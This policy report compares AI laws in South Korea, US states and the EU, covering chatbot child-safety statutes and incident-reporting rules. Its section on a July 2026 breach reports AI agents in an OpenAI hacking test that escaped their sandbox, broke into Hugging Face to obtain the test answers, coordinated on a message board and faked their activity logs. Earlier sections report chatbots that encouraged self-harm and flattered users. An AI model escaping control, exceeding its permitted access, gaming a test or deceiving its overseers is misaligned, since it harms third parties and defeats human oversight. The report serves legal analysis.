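A second amendment cleared the cabinet on 13 October 2026 and is due to take effect in April 2027. It requires people who build training data in government projects to share it through a public site, AI Hub, unless they have grounds for withholding it, such as trade secrets, privacy, copyright or national security. *'AI 데이터의 확보·제공 확대' AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과* (Yeon, 2026) gives the amendment's purpose as making data easier to find and use, and mentions no incident. Neither of these two amendments responds to anything that went wrong, though a less noticed one may also have passed in 2026.

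Legislators proposed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (Ahn, 2026), and all were still pending on 7 August. A few dealt with AI agents or with models that could endanger national security. One would add children and teenagers to the groups that AI policy must protect, and another would extend the high-impact rules to systems that assign work to employees.

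Two bills would narrow or divide the labelling rule, the only duty in the Act that clearly applied to Grok's pictures. A bill of 8 July would exempt simple editing help, such as generating a background or correcting colours. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on AI labelling exemptions* records that it would also exempt cultural products. Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition legislator, proposed that developers add machine-readable marks and that companies offering services to the public add marks people can see. Both proposals have sensible reasons behind them, and providers would still have to label a picture that digitally undresses a stranger. But the proposals respond to industry complaints about the cost of compliance and would not make a tool like Grok any safer.

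### Changes to other statutes

The government enforced a different new law much more strictly. On 24 December 2025, after a long political dispute over false news, the Assembly amended the Network Act to cover false and manipulated information online. Courts can award punitive damages of up to five times the proven loss against some of those who spread it, and large platforms have new duties. Financial News' *KMCC to Enforce 'False Information Law' Without Grace Period* (2026) reported in July that the commission would enforce those duties without a grace period and was also seeking new rules on minors' use of social networks.

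This law also came before the worst of the Grok scandal, so the Grok images did not cause it. It may apply to a deepfake that viewers believe is real. But like the labelling rule, it deals mainly with deception, and a sexual image can humiliate someone even when nobody thinks it is real.

By contrast, the Assembly loosened privacy law for AI developers. On 20 August 2026 it amended the Personal Information Protection Act to let companies develop AI with personal data they have lawfully collected, when pseudonymised or anonymous data would not be enough (Lee Kyung-tae, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열렸다*). Regulators had used the same Act in the two best-known Korean AI cases before Grok.

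### Lee Luda and DeepSeek

The first case involved Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which the start-up Scatter Lab released in December 2020. It soon made abusive remarks about gay and disabled people, and the company suspended it within weeks. People then learned that Scatter Lab had trained it on private messages that about 600,000 users had submitted to the company's other apps, including a dating-advice app. In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won for using this data without proper consent.

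The fine was for the data, although the public outcry had begun with the chatbot's abusive language. No Korean statute then regulated what a chatbot could say, so the commission acted on the part of the incident its law covered. The KMCC did something similar in 2026 when it applied youth protection duties to a service that mostly harmed adults.

In February 2025 the privacy commission began examining DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had become popular around the world within weeks. On the commission's recommendation, the company suspended new downloads in South Korea, but existing users could keep using the app. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, without their consent, to companies in China and the United States. Downloads resumed at the end of that month, after the company changed its privacy terms. The case shows that a foreign AI company may cooperate even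 when the regulator has limited means to force it.

The Lee Luda, DeepSeek and Grok cases suggest that AI incidents in South Korea tend to prompt action from existing regulators first. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and none arose while the AI Basic Act was in force.

### Why the Act stayed as it was

One explanation is that the Act was too new. The ministry wanted companies to learn the rules before it punished anyone, and it planned a task force from February 2026 to review possible revisions, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. Amending a law in its first weeks also makes it harder to follow. This reasonably explains the grace period, but it explains less about the Assembly, which amended the Act before it took effect and again within a year. The KMCC also gave companies no extra time under the revised Network Act, although it had the advantage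 of having enforced that statute for years.

Industrial policy fits the pattern of amendments better. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argued that the government had deliberately weakened the Act by delaying its penalties and narrowing its scope. It quoted the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies still said it would harm their competitiveness.

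The budget also shows that the government gave AI performance priority over safety. Park (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the science ministry's plans for 2027 give 6.149 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion to AI safety and trust. That is a ratio of 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. The figures come from a legislator who wants more money for safety, and they somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because a single purchase of graphics processors costs 3.85 trillion won and safety testing needs much less hardware.

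Grok is an American product, so restricting it alone would not have hurt Korean developers. A general rule on image tools would have applied to Korean companies as well, and a rule aimed at foreign ones risked a trade dispute. The Korea Times reported this worry in January. The worry proved realistic in August, when the US House Judiciary Committee (2026) wrote to the KMCC's chairman about the amended Network Act, as part of an inquiry into foreign laws that it believes lead companies to censor speech in the United States.

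The third explanation is that criminal law already covered much of the problem. Because of its 2024 amendments, South Korea did not need a new offence of creating sexual deepfakes in January 2026, whereas Britain did. The government has since made this approach official. Kim (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* that on 6 November 2026 the presidential AI committee adopted a framework under which ministries should amend existing laws before they propose new ones. The framework reserves rapid legislation for cases where AI misuse poses a real threat to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing law is inadequate. The committee was reacting partly to the 477 bills mentioning AI that legislators had introduced in 29 months.

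This explanation is convincing for users but weak for providers, because the EU and Britain both wrote new rules for them. Industrial policy more likely explains why South Korea did not, and timing contributed, since the Assembly had just finished its amendment when the scandal began. Providers' duties remain an open question. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (Kim, 2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won told an event in Seoul on 16 November that the Act leaves it unclear which companies owe which duties. Kang also said there are too few procedures for deciding who is responsible and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes harm.

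## US states: chatbots, young users and enforcement by attorneys general

American states wrote new rules for chatbots and also sued a chatbot company under older consumer protection laws, mainly in response to the deaths of teenagers. Anyone on X could see the Grok images, but these deaths followed private conversations with chatbots, so the public knows about them mostly from families' allegations in court.

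### The deaths and what the lawsuits allege

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14, after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. According to a statement from Senator Steve Padilla's office, she claims that the company used addictive design and inappropriate subject matter to draw her son in, and that the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" seconds before he ended his life.

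Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claim. A judge rejected that defence in May 2025 and let the case go ahead on the theory that the chatbot was a faulty product, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The parties then settled, which left open whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

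Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' complaint alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him advice on methods. The conversations quoted in the complaint are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but they cannot show whether he would have lived without it. The committee wrote that ChatGPT "allegedly" did these things, but the legislators who named a law after him stated as fact, in *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla), that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

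In September 2025, OpenAI announced that parents could link their accounts to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and be notified if the system detected that the teenager was in acute distress. The following month, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18.

### The first companion chatbot laws

New York passed its law in May 2025. California's SB 243 followed in October, and its author, Senator Steve Padilla, cited Setzer's death. Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings. The table compares the duties in the two laws, using AGORA's copy of *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

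| | New York, 2025 | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering past chats, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | Those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship |
| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses such thoughts, and a referral to a crisis service | A published protocol for preventing such content, and a referral to a crisis service |
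| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For every user, at the start and at least every three hours | For all users if a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors always, and every three hours with a reminder to take a break |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures against showing known minors explicit images or telling them to engage in explicit conduct |
| Reports to the state | None | Yearly from July 2027, on crisis referrals and protocols |
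| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Both laws would clearly have covered Character.AI. If Setzer told the chatbot he was thinking of suicide, the company would have had to refer him to a crisis service. But neither law required it to end the conversation or tell a parent. A phrase like "come home" does not mention suicide, so a filter could easily miss it. SB 243 also left the alleged romance legal, since its rules for minors dealt only with explicit images and direct sexual suggestions.

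It is less clear whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot. New York's definition excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT fit this description. California exempts only chatbots used solely for such purposes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that general-purpose models can be companion chatbots, because many use emotional language and remember earlier chats.

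Reminding users every three hours that a chatbot is not a person may do little good. The committee quoted research suggesting that users often know this already and respond to the chatbot emotionally anyway.

Garcia said after the signing that a chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide, but the law doesn't guarantee that. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" after heavy industry pressure, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. His description understates the importance of the referral duty and the right to sue, but he was right that the protection for minors was weak.

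### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

Steyer's group had sponsored a stronger bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. Language models are unpredictable, so a company could rarely be sure that its chatbot would never do these things. An industry association warned that the bill would "strongly disincentivize" companies from offering chatbots to minors, ArcaMax reported. Newsom gave much the same reason when he vetoed the bill in October 2025, and promised to work on a new one in 2026.

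Early in 2026, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Other child safety groups objected to the measure and to the sponsors' approach, and the sponsors put it on hold. Legislators then used its framework as the starting point for SB 1119.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Several parts of the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), closely match the allegations in the Raine case. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm, discouraging the child from raising health or safety concerns with a suitable adult, simulating romantic interest or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child can use a company's chatbots for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not carry memories from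 one conversation to the next. The memory rules are looser from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings.

SB 243's rules for minors applied only if a company knew that the user was a minor. Under SB 1119, a company must obtain an age signal from the user's device or app store, or treat every user as a child. It must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue.

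The law is weaker on notifying parents. When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, mistakenly wrote that the company must alert parents. The June version of the bill would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk. Under the final law, Raine's parents might still have learned nothing until he had seriously harmed himself. The company would then have had to tell them, if practicable.

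Legislators softened the bill in other ways over the summer. They required independent audits every two years instead of every year, with the first due by 2029, and exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue until 2032. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version unless legislators amended it (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI eventually supported the law. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

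Raine's death was already public when Newsom vetoed AB 1064, so it alone cannot explain why he signed SB 1119 eleven months later. By then the bill had changed. AB 1064 would have made it illegal to offer children a chatbot that could foreseeably cause harm, whereas SB 1119 requires reasonable precautions. Padilla's office said the list of harmful outputs built on AB 1064, and much of the rest came from the ballot measure. This supports the occasion view better than the law's name suggests, although the earlier drafts were also responses to alleged harm from chatbots.

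SB 1119 also deleted SB 243's special duties towards known minors. The replacement duties start on 1 July 2027, but the deletion has no start date of its own, so under California's usual rule it would take effect on 1 January 2027. For the six months in between, companies would apparently have no duty under either law to give minors break reminders or to keep explicit images from them. The self-harm protocol would remain in force for everyone. Another bill, SB 300, could close this gap because it amends the same section. LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) shows that the bill was before an Assembly committee in July.

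SB 1119 protects only users under 18 and does not require a company to warn the police about a planned attack, so it would not have helped the people in some of the other cases on the committee's list. In one, a 23-year-old Texan died by suicide after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. In another, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier over posts about gun violence but had not told the Canadian police.

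### The other bills signed on 10 September

Adam's Law was one of 13 bills on children and technology that Newsom signed that day. Another temporarily bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) linked the package to reports that AI plush toys had explained how to light matches and where to find knives.

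The remaining bills that Wiener and Lecher describe concern social media. One makes companies financially liable if they fail to protect children from harm. Another requires platforms to drop "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for users under 16, or to bar those users. Its authors cited a general mental health crisis among teenagers. The bill would not have applied to a private conversation with ChatGPT or a Character.AI persona.

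### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second chatbot law on 28 October, during her re-election campaign. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, imply that it has a personal relationship with a child, flatter the child or present its output as personal opinion, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary. Companies must check users' ages and offer a way to do so without government identification, LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

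The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, had cited the settlements that Character.AI and Google reached in lawsuits over young users, some of whom had died. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* says that the state's attorney general and Common Sense Media helped develop the text. The bill built on the language of AB 1064, according to the California committee's analysis, so the approach that Newsom rejected became law in New York within about a year. Two advocacy groups in California asked legislators to add elements of the New York bill to SB 1119.

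The ban on simulated relationships would have applied directly to what Garcia alleges about her son. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for a violation, and a court could also order a company to shut the chatbot down. The ban's main weakness is its breadth. A homework helper that tells a child "great work" might count as flattering the child, and the attorney general will have to decide which cases are worth bringing.

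### Attorneys general and older consumer law

State consumer protection laws generally forbid companies to deceive customers or treat them unfairly. They apply to almost any product, so an attorney general can use them against a chatbot company without a new statute. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies and argued that excessively agreeable or delusional chatbot output was a "dark pattern", a design that undermines people's ability to make their own choices. They asked for independent audits, a recall procedure and a ban on output that encourages children to harm themselves.

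On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had opened an investigation in April because the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University had exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT before and during the attack. By the time he sued, Uthmeier had widened the investigation to possible criminal charges, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026). Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) reports that the suit has ten consumer protection counts and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

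In late September Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without outside guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The suit centres on harm to young people, but the request about model development goes well beyond that. It would have a state court supervise the development of AI models, which no state legislature had asked a consumer protection judge to do.

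On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans. They allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls.

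The states had already used this approach against social media. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety shortly before the states sued OpenAI. Meta's settlement gives OpenAI a strong reason to negotiate even if it thinks it could win. A settlement with OpenAI could bring in safeguards faster than a statute, and for adults as well as children, but it would bind only that company.

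California's investigation of xAI over the Grok images also rests on older law. xAI was one of the 13 companies that received the December letter, but the letter dealt with harmful conversations and came before the surge in images. The new chatbot laws would do little about a similar incident. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from making sexual deepfakes for a child, but it does not cover an adult who uses one to make such images of a stranger.

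### How common the harm is

A list of deaths cannot show how often chatbots do harm, and the available figures measure only use and attachment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a February 2025 report in which about half of teenagers said they used companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. Wiener cites a more recent survey in which nearly a third of teenagers found talking with an AI companion at least as satisfying as talking with friends. A teenager who enjoys talking to a chatbot is not necessarily at risk, and a lonely one may have started using it because of existing problems.

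The largest figure comes from OpenAI, whose data suggested that about 560,000 people a week may show signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT. The estimate counts users who appear to be in crisis for any reason, and with so many users, some would be in crisis even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. It is also not limited to children or to suicidal thoughts. Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots, including 15 treated by one doctor in San Francisco, but experts had not said that chatbots cause psychosis.

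There is better evidence for one part of the mechanism, the chatbot's excessive agreeableness. Researchers at Stanford found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with an overly agreeable AI, participants were less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted such systems more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep them agreeable. The study was about everyday disputes, so applying it to a suicidal teenager requires a further inference, though a plausible one. The findings support SB 1119's rule against excessive flattery more strongly than they support its time limits.

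### Whether the limits keep young people from help

The main objection to these laws is that some teenagers talk to a chatbot because they have nobody else. According to the research the committee quoted, the benefits of chatbots include constant availability and freedom from judgement, and they can provide company when human support is hard to find. A company that fears lawsuits may also shut minors out altogether, as Character.AI did. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly argued that California's social media bill would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences".

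Under SB 1119, a company must tell children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. Alerting a parent could save a life, but the warning could also persuade a teenager to say nothing, especially one who is afraid of their parents. If no parent links an account, nobody can relax the default limits, so a teenager with no parent to turn to gets the strictest version of the product. The one-hour limit has no stated exception for a child in crisis.

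Supporters can reply that the help is not reliable. The Raines say the chatbot their son could talk to at any time steered him away from his family. SB 1119 also addresses several of the objections. Companies must offer a referral to a crisis service, may still give children information about abuse or neglect, and need not notify a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. The two-hour daily limit still allows children to use chatbots.

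The reply is convincing about the content rules, because a chatbot can be available to a lonely teenager without encouraging self-harm or discouraging contact with adults. It is less convincing about the time limits, because their value depends on what a teenager does when the session ends. The two-hour cap covers only one company's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches the cap can switch to another company's, possibly one with worse safeguards.

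## The July 2026 breach and the reporting rules that did not cover it

The deaths behind the chatbot laws became public because families sued. When a model misbehaves inside the company developing it, there may be no victim who knows, so officials depend on the company to tell them. California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and California's officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

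### The breach and the disclosures that followed

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated environment. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. KQED, citing a Bloomberg report, said three models were involved. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

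In August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, published an investigation of the breach. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported the main findings. Many copies of the models had been working as agents, without step-by-step human direction. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents left each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

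Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar events. Their agents had broken into other companies' systems after the developers mistakenly gave the agents internet access during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three companies, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

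### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four things. The wording below comes from AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

- Model weights: "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the numbers a model learns in training), if this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Catastrophic harm: "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
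- Loss of control: "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- Deception: a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and also "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The breach did not kill or injure anyone, so SB 53's clauses on model weights and loss of control do not apply. The injury requirement matters most for loss of control. SB 53 does not define that phrase, but it naturally describes models that leave their test environment and attack another company. Under this clause, a developer would not have to report a model that spent weeks inside another company's systems unless someone was killed or injured.

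The legislature did consider damage to property. SB 53 defines the same term again for its whistleblower rules, and that definition includes theft of model weights that results in property damage. Even under that definition, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

The catastrophic harm clause depends on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's models did carry out a cyberattack and evade their developer's control,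 but the harm was far below the required scale.

### The deception clause

The deception clause is the only one that requires no injury or damage, so whether OpenAI had to report depends on it. It applies only if an event meets three conditions.

The first condition is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide it. After August this condition looked much easier to meet because of the METR and Redwood investigation. An agent that fakes its own activity log gives false information to the people monitoring it, which is deception in any ordinary sense, whether or not the agent intended anything.

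The second condition concerns evaluations. The law excludes only an evaluation designed to bring out "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not to see whether the models would escape and falsify records. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena disagreed, and their reading fits the text better. The exclusion appears only in the deception clause, so Mission Local overstated its scope by describing all of SB 53's reporting duties as limited to events outside an evaluation.

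The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to settle. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach was too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage, and that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little. But SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the breach involved both. The statute does not specify how large an increase must be to count as material, and no court has decided the question.

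California officials decided that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither statement specifies which condition the breach failed to meet. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, so officials may have assessed the breach without the evidence of faked logs.

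The state's conclusion is a defensible reading of the text, but not the only one. On the facts known by September, a cautious developer would have had good reason to report. The Anthropic and Meta cases fit the definition less well, because those companies had themselves made internet access possible. The deception clause would not apply to those cases unless the models had also deceived the companies.

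### What a report would have added

OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July, so a report would have been due by 5 August under SB 53's 15-day deadline. By then the company had published its own account, and it told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

The report could have been very short. SB 53 requires the report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena listed what such a report would leave out, including how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

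A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, each penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not mention them.

SB 53's other duties still applied to OpenAI. OpenAI's safety framework had to cover the risk that a model used internally would get around oversight, and a company that violates its own framework faces the same penalty. This could give the attorney general a case even if no incident report was due, but the state would not have learned promptly of a breach this way.

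General American law does not fill this gap. Merken and Scarcella explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material to investors, and that every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour does not affect investors, consumers or personal data.

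### The same breach under other laws

The final version of New York's RAISE Act copies California's four clauses word for word but sets a much shorter deadline (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger prevents a company from delaying its report by putting off that determination. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it imposed no duty in July.

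New York had earlier adopted a broader text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. That version covered several kinds of event if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of a technical control. The breach fits both descriptions, and neither required injury or deception. The text defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could still have argued that the breach was not evidence of a greater risk of such harm. That argument would have been harder to win than in California, because it would have been OpenAI's main defence instead of one of three.

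Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the resulting compromise, which kept some of New York's provisions but took much of its text from SB 53. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, less than four months before the breach. The original version's terms would have put it in force by then.

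Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the event should be classified the same way there. Illinois's reporting deadline matters only if the event meets that definition.

The EU AI Act takes a different approach. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. They must also inform national authorities where appropriate. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

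- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list still requires harm, but it has no billion-dollar threshold. The breach could qualify if the models took personal data, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. In July, Hugging Face did not yet know whether the models had taken customer or partner data. An intrusion that the victim stopped within days is less likely to count as serious harm to property. The Act's duties also may not apply to one of OpenAI's two models, because they cover models a company has placed on the EU market and that model was unreleased.

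The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. Companies that have signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI, commit to sending a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face case fits that description fairly well. But a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's legal definition, and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the breach.

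| Rule | Would OpenAI have had to report? | What the answer depends on | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, according to the state; arguable on the text | Whether the breach showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, final RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Arguable, as in California | The same question | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
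| New York, RAISE Act as first signed (replaced) | Probably | Whether the breach was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Arguable, as in California | The same question | A state agency | Not compared |
| EU AI Act | Unclear | Whether the models took personal data; whether the duty covers an unreleased model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
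| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Probably | Whether the breach was "serious" | AI Office | 5 days for a first report |

None of these rules clearly covers the breach, even though the models attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. The two that come closest are a text that New York abandoned and a code that companies sign voluntarily.

### How California arrived at its definition

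California considered a broader law in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and hire outside auditors. It would also have created a state board with power to update which models the law covered. The bill's reporting rule resembled New York's original text. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request.

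Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom against the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". He vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he objected that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost, not on how people used them. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". A year later he signed a law whose reporting duty mostly begins after people have died or been injured.

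SB 53 grew out of an expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The report recommended requiring developers to report adverse events so that the state could gather evidence about risks. According to the committee's September 2025 analysis, legislators changed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that "actually result in harm", cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed independent audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

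The analysis does not specify which categories of incident had been broader, so it is unclear whether an earlier draft would have covered the breach. It does show that legislators chose to require harm, so the gap was not just a drafting accident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

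Legislators also made the definition of "critical safety incident" hard to update. When Mission Local asked about the breach, Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the annual review the law requires covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power too. New York's new office, by contrast, can add reporting requirements through regulations.

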